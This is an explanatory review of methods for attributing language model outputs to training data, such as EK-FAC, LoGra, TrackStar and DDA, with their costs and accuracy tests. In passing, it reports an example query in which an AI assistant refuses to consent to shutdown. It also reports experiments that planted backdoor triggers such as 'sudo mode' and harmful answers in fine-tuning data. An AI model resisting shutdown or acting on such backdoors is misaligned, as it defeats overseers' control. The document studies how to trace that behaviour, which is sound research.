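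They compared these approaches by fine-tuning Llama 3.2-1B on half of the candidate data, with K = 2 for selection during training. The table shows perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on test questions, so lower is better.

| Selection method | All parameters trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, after a complete run | 2.152 | 1.955 |
| AdamW-influence, after a complete run | 1.957 | 1.868 |
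| SGD formula, during training | 2.029 | 1.810 |
| AdamW-influence, during training | 1.886 | 1.764 |

Selecting during training with the matching optimizer gave the best result in both columns, but its lead over AdamW-influence after a complete run was within the margin of error when 80% of the data was kept instead of half. The shorter horizon may not be the only reason for the improvement, because selection during training uses the model's current parameters, while the other approach uses scores from an earlier run.

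The best horizon was longer at lower learning rates. For a small MNIST network, it was 5 steps at 10⁻², 10 steps at 10⁻³ and 25 steps at 10⁻⁴. This fits the error analysis, since predictions stay accurate for more steps when each step is smaller. The shortest horizon tested was K = 2, so the comparison doesn't show how much looking ahead improves on the immediate effect alone.

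## How are influence scores computed for models with billions of parameters?

Following a whole training run takes records that few developers keep, so most attribution work on large language models applies influence functions to one finished model. With Gauss-Newton curvature G and damping λ, the score of a training example z on a query q is

(1/n) ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Two parts of this formula take a lot of computation. One is multiplying the query's gradient by the inverse curvature, which can take LiSSA thousands of steps for a single query. The other is computing the gradient of every training example, which means running the entire training corpus through the model again. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) estimate in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that one such pass often costs more than a million dollars for a large language model.

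Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, reduced both computational requirements enough to study models with up to 52 billion parameters. Earlier work had applied influence functions to models with at most 300 million parameters.

### Two small matrices per layer

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the inverse of G. It first treats the layers as independent, which splits G into one block per layer. Each block is still far too large. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its block has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries and would take up more than a petabyte.

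The next approximation uses the structure of a layer's gradient. For one token, the gradient on the weight from input j to output i is gᵢaⱼ, where a is the vector of the layer's inputs and g is the gradient of the loss at its outputs. The curvature entry for this weight and the weight from input l to output k is therefore the average of gᵢgₖaⱼaₗ. An older method, K-FAC, assumes that inputs and output gradients are statistically independent, so that the average splits in two:

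average(gᵢgₖaⱼaₗ) ≈ average(gᵢgₖ) · average(aⱼaₗ)

The averages of gᵢgₖ form a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix B, and the averages of aⱼaₗ form another, A. Together they have 34 million entries. If V is the query's gradient for the layer, arranged as a matrix with one row per output and one column per input, its product with the inverse is B⁻¹VA⁻¹. The program inverts A and B once per model, and each query then takes a few matrix multiplications.

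The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, and that a = 1 with g = 3 half the time and a = 3 with g = 1 the other half. The true curvature is the average of (ga)², which is 9. K-FAC instead multiplies the average of g² by the average of a². Both are 5, so it gets 25. Without damping, every score would be about a third of its correct size.

EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors, the perpendicular directions along which the approximate curvature acts separately, but measures the curvature along each one from actual gradients. The example has only one direction, so EK-FAC gets exactly 9. In a real layer, K-FAC's directions may also be wrong, and EK-FAC doesn't correct them. To apply the damped inverse, EK-FAC rotates V into these directions, divides each entry by the measured curvature plus λ, and rotates the result back.

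Transformers, the networks used in current language models, apply the same weights to every token, so the gradient of a text is a sum over its tokens. The curvature for a text of 500 tokens is 500 times that of a single token if the tokens' gradients are unrelated, and 250,000 times if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues find the eigenvectors as if the tokens' gradients were unrelated, but they measure the curvature along those eigenvectors from the summed gradients, which captures at least part of the difference.

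Grosse and colleagues apply all this only to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a transformer's parameters. They treat the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, as fixed. Memory is still a problem, because EK-FAC stores three times as many numbers as there are weights in a square layer, and more than five times as many for a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs. For the largest models, they therefore also split the curvature within each layer into smaller blocks.

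### Searching the training texts

EK-FAC does not reduce the computation needed for the training gradients. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce it. One was to filter the corpus with TF-IDF, a keyword-matching formula, and compute gradients only for the 10,000 texts that best matched the query. This is quick, but it misses influential texts that share few words with the query, and those are often the most interesting cases.

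The alternative was to share the work between queries. A training text's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so one pass through the data can serve many queries if their preconditioned gradients (each query's gradient multiplied by the inverse curvature) all fit in memory. Each preconditioned gradient is normally as large as the layers under study. Grosse and colleagues compress its matrix for each layer to rank 32 (a sum of 32 outer products), which takes 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million for a 4,096 by 4,096 layer. On the 52-billion-parameter model, the compression hardly changed the scores, and it let them handle hundreds of queries at once.

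They still could not search the whole corpus. They estimated that, for most queries, they would have to search about 5 million random texts to find ten as influential as the keyword filter's top ten. They searched at least 10 million texts of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens. The rest of the corpus may well contain texts with more influence than any they found.

Retraining was not feasible, so EK-FAC was tested against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the local quantity that influence functions approximate in deep networks. On small regression and image tasks, and on a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and both did better than plain dot products between gradients. With ten queries, EK-FAC was also far faster than LiSSA. These tests show that EK-FAC's approximation of the inverse works about as well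 as LiSSA's, but they don't show that the PBRF predicts the results of retraining. They also stop at 810 million parameters, well short of the models in the main experiments.

### What the scores showed in models of different sizes

Grosse and colleagues compared pretrained models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The clearest pattern was that influence became more abstract as models grew. One query was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but were about subjects like Anglican bishops in early America. For the largest, the most influential text was a science fiction scene in which a crew says goodbye to the ship's computer, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert.

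The same happened with a math problem about selling hair clips. For the smallest model, the influential example was a court case about the clips on an elevator hoist, while the largest model's top texts worked through other math problems. English texts that were influential for an English query had almost no influence on its Korean and Turkish translations in the smallest model, but their influence on the translations grew with model size. For simple facts, such as how economists measure inflation, even the smallest model's top texts often contained the answer.

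Influence was spread over many texts. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a text would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues plotted eight queries for the largest model, and no text scored that high for any of them. Scores above 0.1 were rare. Famous quotations differed from other queries in that their top texts always contained the quoted passage.

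On average, the influence was also spread evenly over the layers, which is a reason not to score only the last one. But it was concentrated in the upper layers for quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics, code and translation.

The most surprising result was that influence depended on word order. Grosse and colleagues invented the fact that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and wrote training texts that stated it in different ways. Texts that gave the office before the name had a strong influence on a query asking for the name. Texts that gave the name first had much less influence, all of it from the name, since deleting the office made no difference.

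The results for translation were similar. A bilingual text about a singer had an influence of 0.116 on the English-to-Chinese passage about playing frisbee with a dog. Moving each Chinese sentence in front of its English version reduced the influence to 0.030, not much above the 0.020 for the Chinese text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that a transformer represents earlier tokens in its lower layers and predicts the next ones in its upper layers. Training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first President" would then change how the lower layers represent the name, but not the upper layers needed to produce it. They add that influence functions describe only small changes around the final parameters, so a model might still learn the reversed fact in a way that the scores don't capture.

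Grosse and colleagues chose these examples somewhat selectively. They left out texts whose influence came almost entirely from a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, and they don't know whether such scores are errors. For a few queries, they show the second, third or fourth most influential text instead of the first. But the trend with model size appears across many kinds of query, and this selection alone is unlikely to have produced it.

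### LoGra: compressing before multiplying

With EK-FAC, each new batch of queries requires another pass over the training data because the gradients are too large to store. At two bytes per number, one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, so a million of them would take up 16 petabytes. TRAK shrinks gradients with random projection, but computing each full gradient and then projecting it is too computationally demanding at this size. LoGra (low-rank gradient projection), developed by Choe and colleagues, never computes the full gradient.

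A layer's gradient on a text with T tokens is a sum of products of forward and backward activations, g₁a₁ᵀ + … + g_Ta_Tᵀ. LoGra multiplies each input vector aₜ by a small matrix Pᵢ and each output gradient gₜ by another, Pₒ, and only then forms the products:

compressed gradient = Σ (Pₒgₜ)(Pᵢaₜ)ᵀ, summed over the tokens t

The result equals the full gradient projected with a large matrix whose entries are all the products of an entry of Pᵢ and an entry of Pₒ. If Pᵢ and Pₒ each project to 64 dimensions, every layer contributes 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers per text.

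Choe and colleagues put the projection matrices for an 8-billion-parameter model at about 1 gigabyte, against 128 terabytes for ordinary projection. One can check this by imagining that all 8 billion weights sit in square layers of 4,096 by 4,096, which makes 477 layers:

| | Numbers per layer | Memory for all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary projection | 4,096 × 16.8 million | about 130 terabytes |
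| LoGra | 2 × 64 × 4,096 | 1.0 gigabyte |

LoGra attaches a small extra path to each layer, which applies Pᵢ, then a 64 × 64 matrix of zeros, then Pₒᵀ. Because the matrix is all zeros, the path doesn't change the model's output. The gradient on this matrix is the compressed gradient, so ordinary training software can compute it. Choe and colleagues' library, LogIX, records these gradients with a few extra lines in an existing training script and saves them to disk. A later query requires only its own gradient and a search through the stored ones.

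Choe and colleagues tested accuracy on small models that they could retrain up to 1,800 times: a simple network on pictures of clothing, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They measured the LDS and the effect of removing the highest-scoring examples. LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC but clearly better than gradient dot products. It also did clearly better than TRAK on the two image tasks, the only ones where they could run TRAK. Each method had only one trained model, as is usual with large language models. This puts TRAK at a disadvantage, because most of its accuracy comes from using many models.

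One variant of LoGra chooses its projections from the eigenvectors of K-FAC's two matrices, to keep the directions with the most curvature. This variant did better than random projections on the image tasks but worse on GPT-2, so Choe and colleagues used random projections for the larger language models.

### Speed and storage

Choe and colleagues ran the speed test on Llama3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, using one A100 graphics processor and 1 billion tokens of web text. The table shows how many pairs of a training text and a query each method scored per second.

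| Method | Training texts per batch | Queries per batch | Pairs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 4 | 4 | 12.2 |
| LoGra | 256 | 4 | 1,599.6 |
| LoGra | 256 | 256 | 79,003.9 |

At its best speed, LoGra is almost 6,500 times as fast as EK-FAC. When both methods process four queries at a time, it is 131 times as fast. The rest of the gain comes from comparing each stored gradient with more queries once it is in memory. EK-FAC could also compare each gradient with many queries if it used the rank-32 compression of Grosse and colleagues, so the larger figure probably overstates LoGra's advantage for someone with hundreds of queries.

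The speeds also exclude the initial pass that computes and stores the gradients. At LoGra's rate of 4,696 tokens per second, this pass takes 59 hours for 1 billion tokens. Scoring 256 queries against all the stored texts then takes under two hours, while Choe and colleagues estimate 11,300 hours for EK-FAC.

The stored gradients took up 3.5 terabytes. Llama 3's own pretraining corpus had 15 trillion tokens, which is 15,000 times as many. Multiplying everything by 15,000 gives:

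| | 1 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stored gradients | 3.5 terabytes | 52.5 petabytes |
| Computing and storing them | 59 GPU-hours | 890,000 GPU-hours |
| Scoring 256 queries | 1.7 GPU-hours | 26,000 GPU-hours |

At the cloud prices that Choe and colleagues quote, $4 an hour for the processor and $0.03 an hour for a terabyte of storage, the initial pass would cost about $3.5 million and storing the gradients would cost almost $14 million a year. An index of this size that went unused for more than about three months would therefore be cheaper to delete and recompute. Choe and colleagues argue that storage is much cheaper than computation, which is true for an index that people use often.

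This calculation assumes the same model, processor, compression and text length as in the experiment. Text length matters because LoGra stores one compressed gradient per text, however long the text is. Dividing the same data into texts four times as long would cut storage to a quarter, but the scores would no longer show which part of a long text mattered. With 64 dimensions per side, storage grows with the number of layers but not with their width, though wider layers might need more dimensions for the same accuracy.

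The training texts that LoGra found for Llama3 and GPT2-Xl generally resembled the model's output. For a reply about a product for manipulating dreams, it returned a scientific article on inducing lucid dreams. Choe and colleagues normalised the scores with a form of RelatIF to get these results, because without normalisation LoGra kept returning outliers with large gradients. With Pythia-1.4B, a weaker model, the top texts often seemed unrelated to the output. The researchers suggest that incoherent output may have uninformative gradients, or that the billion tokens they searched may have contained nothing relevant.

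### What the approximations cost

Each shortcut moves the curvature further from the true Hessian. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) measured how much accuracy each one loses, using networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. The study trained them on 1,617 64-pixel images of handwritten digits and computed the LDS from about 5,000 retrainings per setting. More accurate curvature gave better scores throughout. The exact Hessian did about as well as the Gauss-Newton version or better, followed in order by Gauss-Newton with separate layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

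They then split the total loss between the exact Hessian and K-FAC into steps. These are the results for a network with eight layers, after 10 and 1,000 passes through the data:

| Approximation | Curvature error, 10 passes | Loss in LDS, 10 passes | Curvature error, 1,000 passes | Loss in LDS, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton instead of the Hessian | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Separate layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
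| EK-FAC instead of the exact blocks | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| K-FAC instead of EK-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

An approximation that adds little error to the curvature can therefore make the influence scores much less accurate. Early in training, most of the drop in LDS came from replacing the Hessian. After 1,000 passes, nearly half came from ignoring the links between layers, which EK-FAC can't restore. Another 39% came from leaving out the eigenvalue correction, so the correction was well worth the small amount of extra compute. But the methods' LDS values were closer together by then, so these are shares of a smaller drop.

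It is unclear how far this applies to language models. The links between layers mattered more in deeper networks, and language models are very deep. But Hong and colleagues cite a proof that links between blocks of parameters become relatively weak as the number of possible outputs grows, and a language model has tens of thousands of possible output tokens. The proof, however, covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, before training.

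Bae and colleagues found that errors in computing the inverse were tiny compared with the gap between influence functions and retraining, but they compared single removals in single training runs. Hong and colleagues removed half the data and averaged over 50 random seeds. Averaging removes much of the noise that separates one run from another, which probably makes errors in the curvature easier to see than in Bae and colleagues' experiments.

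Researchers agree less about large models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, attribute poor results partly to unavoidable errors in estimating the product with the inverse Hessian. Sindlinger and colleagues think that leaving out the curvature and taking the cosine between projected gradients may be a better choice than it sounds. When Grosse and colleagues left out the curvature in their tests, the correlation with the PBRF fell on every task, but they used dot products, which are more vulnerable to outliers than cosines.

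Projection also adds error. Hu and colleagues show that damping determines how far one can safely compress, as it does with TRAK. Without damping, each side of LoGra's two-sided projection needs at least as many dimensions as the rank of the matrix it compresses, A or B. That could mean 4,096 dimensions for a layer with 4,096 inputs, so projecting to 64 could have an error guarantee only with damping.

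With damping, each side needs a number of dimensions proportional to the effective dimension of its matrix, computed with λ divided by the largest eigenvalue of the other matrix. For example, suppose A and B both have eigenvalues of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and λ is 0.01. The effective dimension is 2.5 on each side, so their product is 6.2, while the effective dimension of the layer's full curvature matrix is only 4.7. LoGra may therefore need to store more numbers than ordinary projection for the same guarantee, but it is much easier to compute.

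Hu and colleagues also identify an error that particularly affects new queries. A query's gradient can have a component that is orthogonal to every training gradient. This component doesn't affect the exact score, but after projection it overlaps with the training gradients and adds noise. Their upper bound on this noise shrinks with the square root of the number of projected dimensions and grows quickly as damping gets weaker. Combining weak damping with strong compression is therefore risky, so it makes sense to tune the two together.

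### Smaller stand-ins

Calculating the scores on a smaller model also saves compute. Developers often use one from the same family as the target model, but its gradients may differ from the target's. In *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) build the smaller model from the target itself, using a method called IProX.

IProX replaces each large weight matrix with a product of two thin ones. The standard method keeps the new weights as close as possible to the old ones. In a test on a small network, this preserved the loss fairly well, but the ranking of influence scores deteriorated much faster. IProX instead penalizes errors more heavily in directions where the layer's inputs are large or the loss is sensitive. It estimates these directions from the same two averages that K-FAC uses. It then briefly trains the compressed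 model to match the target model's gradients and outputs.

In the main test, Chen and colleagues used TracIn scores to select 5% of a set of instructions and answers, fine-tuned the target model on the selection, and averaged its results on three benchmarks. For two of the four target models, the averages were:

| Model used for scoring | Llama3.2-3B as target | Qwen3-4B as target |
|---|---|---|
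| The target itself | 49.05 | 64.69 |
| Smaller model from the same family | 47.35 (1B) | 63.81 (1.7B) |
| IProX, strong compression | 47.54 (1.3B) | 64.18 (1.5B) |
| IProX, light compression | 48.97 (2.5B) | 65.32 (3.1B) |

Scoring with Llama3.2-3B itself took about 90 minutes. IProX took 43 to 51 minutes, including the time to build the compressed stand-in, and the ready-made 1B model took 40. The strongly compressed stand-in was only slightly better than the ready-made model and no faster, while the lightly compressed one gave a clearer improvement.

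For three of the four targets, the lightly compressed model selected better data than the target itself. This helps data selection, but it also means the benchmarks don't measure how closely IProX reproduces the target's scores. On this evidence, someone who wants to explain a particular answer has little reason to prefer the compressed model's scores. The savings are also limited, because IProX leaves the word embeddings and output layer uncompressed, and earlier work found that model quality falls sharply at very low ranks.

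### Libraries for larger models

By 2026, several open-source libraries offered these methods, so people didn't have to write them from scratch. Bergson stores full or projected gradients and works with a widely used training program from Hugging Face. It includes MAGIC, SOURCE, EK-FAC and TrackStar, a method for searching pretraining data. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a competing library and compares it with Bergson.

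Much of dattri-LLM's speed comes from choosing how to represent each layer's gradient. The library can store either the full gradient matrix or the vectors aₜ and gₜ from which it is built, and both give exactly the same dot products. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer and a text of 512 tokens, the vectors take up a quarter of the space the matrix does, but beyond 2,048 tokens the matrix is smaller. Comparing two texts through their vectors also means comparing every token in one with every token in the other, which gets slow for long texts. For each layer, the library estimates how many operations each option needs and uses the one that needs fewer.

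Liu and colleagues timed the libraries on Qwen language models with 0.5 billion to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 GPUs with 141 GB of memory each. The table gives dattri-LLM's throughput as a multiple of each competitor's, for the model sizes that competitor could handle.

| Competing library | Method | dattri-LLM's relative throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Bergson | Gradient dot products | 1.4 to 8.9 times |
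| Kronfluence | Gradient dot products | 2.7 to 3.5 times |
| LogIX | K-FAC and EK-FAC | 3.8 times on average |

The comparison with LogIX used the same compression and batch size for both libraries. dattri-LLM had a larger lead over Bergson and Kronfluence on K-FAC and EK-FAC, but it used compressed curvature matrices while those two used full-sized ones. This difference also helps explain why dattri-LLM needed only 14% of Bergson's memory on a 3-billion-parameter model. All these figures come from dattri-LLM's developers, who had an interest in the outcome.

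Only dattri-LLM completed all three methods on a model with 110 billion parameters, twice the size of the largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied. It used a single machine's worth of processors. But each run scored only 512 training texts of 512 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens in total. The runs show that the computation fits in memory, but not that searching a pretraining corpus is feasible with a model of that size, since a search would still require a gradient for every text.

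Liu and colleagues also checked accuracy by removing single texts and repeating the training run. For GPT-2, AdamW-influence with full gradients reached a rank correlation of 0.845 with the true effects and took less time than Bergson's version of MAGIC, which reached 0.833. They ran the test on models of up to 7 billion parameters, but each training run had only 512 short texts and 16 steps, so errors had little time to build up.

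The library can also use the scores while a model is training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on general instructions to improve its summaries of chat conversations. At each step, the library compared every example's gradient with the gradient on sample conversations, and dropped the half of the batch with the lowest scores. Perplexity on the test conversations was 5.11 when the library selected examples separately for each layer, compared with 6.31 when it used all the data. This avoids the storage problem because the library can discard each gradient right after using it.

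## How accurate are the scores on language models?

Computing the linear datamodeling score requires retraining the model at least 100 times. If each retraining uses a random half of the data, the test takes at least fifty times as much compute as the original training run, which rules it out for a frontier model. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have run the test on smaller language models, but that running it on much larger ones is infeasible.

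Some researchers test the scores by retraining small models. The largest model in LoGra's accuracy tests was GPT-2. Deng and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.2-1B gave rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.67, depending on the learning rate. Retraining tests cause and effect directly, but the results may not carry over to large models, since Grosse and colleagues found that different kinds of text become influential as models grow.

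The tail-patch test instead takes a single training step on one retrieved text, starting from the final checkpoint, and measures how much the probability of the query's answer changes. This shows the effect of training on the text once more rather than the effect of removing it from the training data. If a hundred documents state a fact and the model already gives it a probability of 99%, another step on any of them can add at most one percentage point, even though the model learned the fact from them. The test also suits gradient dot products, because they estimate the effect of such a step.

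Researchers can also check what the retrieved texts contain, for example whether they state the fact in the query or are examples the researchers planted. This needs no retraining and works on a model of any size, but it assumes that researchers know in advance which texts matter. If a method returns a text that doesn't state the fact, the method may be wrong, or the text may have helped the model in some other way.

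### TrackStar: searching a whole pretraining corpus

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced the tail-patch test and an attribution method called TrackStar. They pretrained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on two passes through English C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. They searched the entire corpus, whereas Grosse and colleagues had searched about 5 billion tokens of theirs. The queries were 5,415 facts, written as prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:".

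TrackStar's score is the cosine between G(z) and G(q), the processed gradients of the training text and the query, where

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z, θ) / √V)

The gradient covers all parameters except the word embeddings, and for a query it is computed only from the answer's tokens. V holds the average squared gradient for each parameter, which the optimizer already recorded during training. Dividing by √V keeps a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating the score. P is the two-sided projection that LoGra uses, and here it reduces the gradient for each text to 65,536 numbers.

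R corrects for curvature. Each of the two gradients gets half of the correction, so their dot product contains R⁻¹. TRAK builds its matrix from the training gradients alone, but when Chang and colleagues did this, the top results largely copied the wording of the prompts. They therefore used a mixture:

R = λR_query + (1 − λ)R_train

R_query is computed from the query gradients. Prompts about countries share the same wording, so their gradients have large components in common, and R_query shrinks those components. Chang and colleagues chose λ to reduce the weight of about 1,000 such directions.

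The compressed gradients for C4 took up 87 terabytes. The researchers also ran a more controlled search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they state. For C4, another language model judged whether each passage stated the fact. The Wikipedia sentences are separate from the training corpus, so searching them tests what they would teach the model rather than what they did teach it.

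The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. MRR is the mean reciprocal rank of the first text that states the fact, and the tail-patch score is the average change in the answer's probability over the top ten texts.

| Method | Wikipedia, MRR | Wikipedia, tail-patch | C4, MRR | C4, tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
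| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% | – | – |
| Gradient dot product, divided by √V | – | – | 0.003 | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine, divided by √V | 0.300 | +0.71% | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | +0.52% | – | – |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding texts that state a fact, but TrackStar's texts raised the answer's probability by more than twice as much as those from keyword search. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern with reworded prompts.

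Most of TrackStar's advantage over plain dot products comes from normalising the gradients. Without this, the C4 search often returned long, irrelevant passages. Normalising also improves the tail-patch score, which is a little surprising because a step on a text with a large gradient should change the model more. Chang and colleagues conclude that normalising removes noise. Another possible reason is that their optimizer, Adafactor, limits the length of each update.

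Small tests can make a method look more accurate than it is, as TRAK's results show. When each query had only about 300 wrong candidates, Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK had an MRR of 0.401, close to Park and colleagues' result for mT5-small. With all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, its MRR fell to 0.001. They attribute this mainly to the lack of normalisation and to the factor 1 − p, which TRAK averages over a whole text instead of applying to each token.

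### Texts that state a fact and texts that make it more likely

Even the sentences labelled as stating a fact raised the probability of that fact less than the passages TrackStar chose did. This may be because the model sometimes infers an answer from a name without having learned the fact. For example, it correctly answered Addis Ababa when asked where Alemayehu Shumye died. TrackStar ranked a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes about Ethiopia, as the most influential passage, followed by a comment about a song called "Addis Ababa Bete" by a singer named Alemayehu Eshete. Neither passage mentions Shumye, and the model may have learned nothing about him.

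Other texts show a pattern or supply one step of an inference. For the prompt about whom Disneyland is named after, the top passage stated that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. For the prompt about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam. For facts that occur 100 to 1,000 times in C4, almost 40% of the top ten texts stated the fact and another 40% contained at least part of one of the names in it.

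For the most common facts, fewer of the top texts stated the fact. Some of these prompts were badly formed, but the model had probably also learned many of the facts early in training, so their gradients were small at the final checkpoint. In line with this, the texts TrackStar retrieved from Wikipedia raised the answer's probability by 1.42% when the model had got the fact wrong and by 0.69% when it had got it right.

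But some results were errors. When the query was about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top text described a gaming podcast. The low MRR therefore reflects both real indirect influence and mistakes, and the tail-patch scores show only that the retrieved texts helped on average. The MRR rose with model size and longer training, so better models seem to rely more on texts that state the fact.

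### Failures on fine-tuned models

Li and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b with LoRA on small data sets where they believed they knew which examples should matter. They tested LiSSA, plain gradient dot products and DataInf, a faster approximation of influence functions. Their baseline was RepSim, which compares the model's internal activations on the training text and the query.

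The training data for one task mixed 20 answers to harmful requests with harmless instructions. Training on harmless instructions alone left Llama2 safe, but after training on the mixture it complied with about 90% of new harmful requests. The most influential example for a harmful answer should therefore be one of the 20. Other tasks used several classes of examples, such as ten ways of transforming a sentence, and the most influential example should come from the query's class. In another test, trigger phrases such as "sudo mode" were planted in the training data to switch on harmful behaviour, and the most influential examples should contain the same trigger as the query.

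The table shows how often the top example was of the expected kind, with the range across the three gradient-based methods.

| Task | Llama2, gradient methods | Llama2, RepSim | Mistral, gradient methods | Mistral, RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful and 20 harmless examples | 93–95% | 98% | 83–93% | 100% |
| 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples | 0–7% | 98% | 10–21% | 96% |
| Emotions, 5 classes | 27–33% | 89% | 36–44% | 92% |
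| Sentence transformations, 10 classes | 14–39% | 100% | 32–54% | 100% |
| Arithmetic, 10 classes | 98–99% | 100% | 94–96% | 100% |
| Backdoors, 5 triggers | 26–43% | 100% | 16–20% | 96% |

RepSim's lead is smaller beyond the top example. With 230 harmless examples, RepSim's top 20 contained 51% of the harmful examples on Llama2 and only 16% on Mistral. The gradient methods found 10% to 14%.

Li and colleagues blame the failures partly on damping. A LoRA model's Hessian has significant curvature in only a few directions, so with damping λ its inverse is close to 1/λ times the identity matrix. Influence functions then reduce to dot products between gradients. This fits the results, since LiSSA and plain dot products scored almost the same. But the approximation is inaccurate in the few directions with significant curvature, and training gradients tend to point in those directions. For a curvature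 of 1 and a damping of 0.1, the correct factor is 0.91, while the approximation gives 10. The similar scores may therefore mean that the damping was too strong, or LiSSA too inaccurate, for the curvature to have any effect.

The gradient methods' accuracy also fluctuated during fine-tuning, while RepSim's stayed high. This suggests that the gradient methods' accuracy depends on how far training has converged.

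"Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?" gives several reasons why influence functions perform poorly, the most fundamental being that changes in parameters don't reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning moved Llama2's parameters by a distance of 0.13 whether the data was harmful or harmless, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. This is weak evidence against influence functions, because an influence score also depends on the direction of the shift, and two shifts of the same length can have opposite effects on the query.

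Another objection is that these tests reward similarity. An example from the query's class need not be the one that most changed the answer, and RepSim may do well because activations separate classes well. This objection is weaker for the harmful examples, since they clearly caused the harmful behaviour. But the scores Li and colleagues describe are not normalised, and in the Wikipedia search by Chang and colleagues, normalising alone raised the MRR of gradient dot products from 0.064 to 0.266.

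### Subtracting the base model's scores

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, offer a remedy for the convergence problem. They did not write it as a reply to Li and colleagues, but it addresses the same setting. A fine-tuned model starts from a base model that already knows a lot, and it rarely reaches a minimum of the fine-tuning loss. Its gradients therefore partly reflect what it knew beforehand and how long training lasted. Their method, DDA, computes

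(1/N) Σ ∇L(q, θᵢ)·∇L(z, θᵢ) − ∇L(q, θ₀)·∇L(z, θ₀), summed over the N epochs i

where θ₀ are the base model's parameters and θᵢ those after epoch i. Averaging over epochs evens out differences in how well the model fits the data, and subtracting the base model's score removes similarities that existed before fine-tuning. DDA then takes the difference between the scores for outputs that contain an error and outputs that don't.

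Wu and colleagues planted errors in a set of 204,054 news articles with summaries. In half the relevant summaries, for example, they replaced "England" with "China". The altered summaries made up about 2% of the data. They then fine-tuned three models with about 7 billion parameters each and scored each method by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random altered summary above a random unaltered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

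Averaged over four planted errors, DDA's AUC was 92% on LLaMA2, 90% on Qwen2 and 87% on Mistral. Keyword search reached 74%. The averages for TRAK, for a normalised version of TracIn and for an earlier method based on contrasting outputs were all between 57% and 69%. For "England" and "China" on LLaMA2, DDA's AUC fell from 93% to 85% without the averaging and to 68% without the subtraction, so the main problem was what the base model had already learned.

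Some of the failures Li and colleagues found may therefore be correctable. But Wu and colleagues didn't compare DDA with RepSim or repeat the earlier tasks, and DDA requires the user to recognise the error and supply examples of correct output.

### A shared benchmark

Results from such tasks depend heavily on how researchers set them up. DATE-LM, the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, therefore tests every method with the same models, data and selection rules. It compares keyword search and activation similarity with gradient dot products and cosines, EK-FAC, DataInf, LESS and a data selection method called MATES, but it doesn't test every method on every task.

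One task is to choose training data. For pretraining, the benchmark trains a checkpoint for only 200 more steps on the chosen texts, then tests it on seven question-answering and reasoning benchmarks. Another task is to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 ordinary conversations. A harder version adds safe refusals of harmful requests, which look much like the unsafe examples. The last task is to find the texts behind a fact. One version uses paraphrased texts so that methods can't succeed by matching words.

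No method was best on all the tasks, and methods that don't estimate influence sometimes matched or beat those that do. The attribution methods did much worse at finding unsafe examples once the data included safe refusals that resembled them. They had apparently relied partly on the topic or style of the conversations, which a test without those refusals would not reveal.

### Checking that the model learned from the data

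Few of these tests show that the model learned a behaviour from the texts researchers expect a method to find. In work from November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues checked this by training one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus after removing every sentence they could find with a certain property. They used only queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The models were GPT-2 small and medium, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

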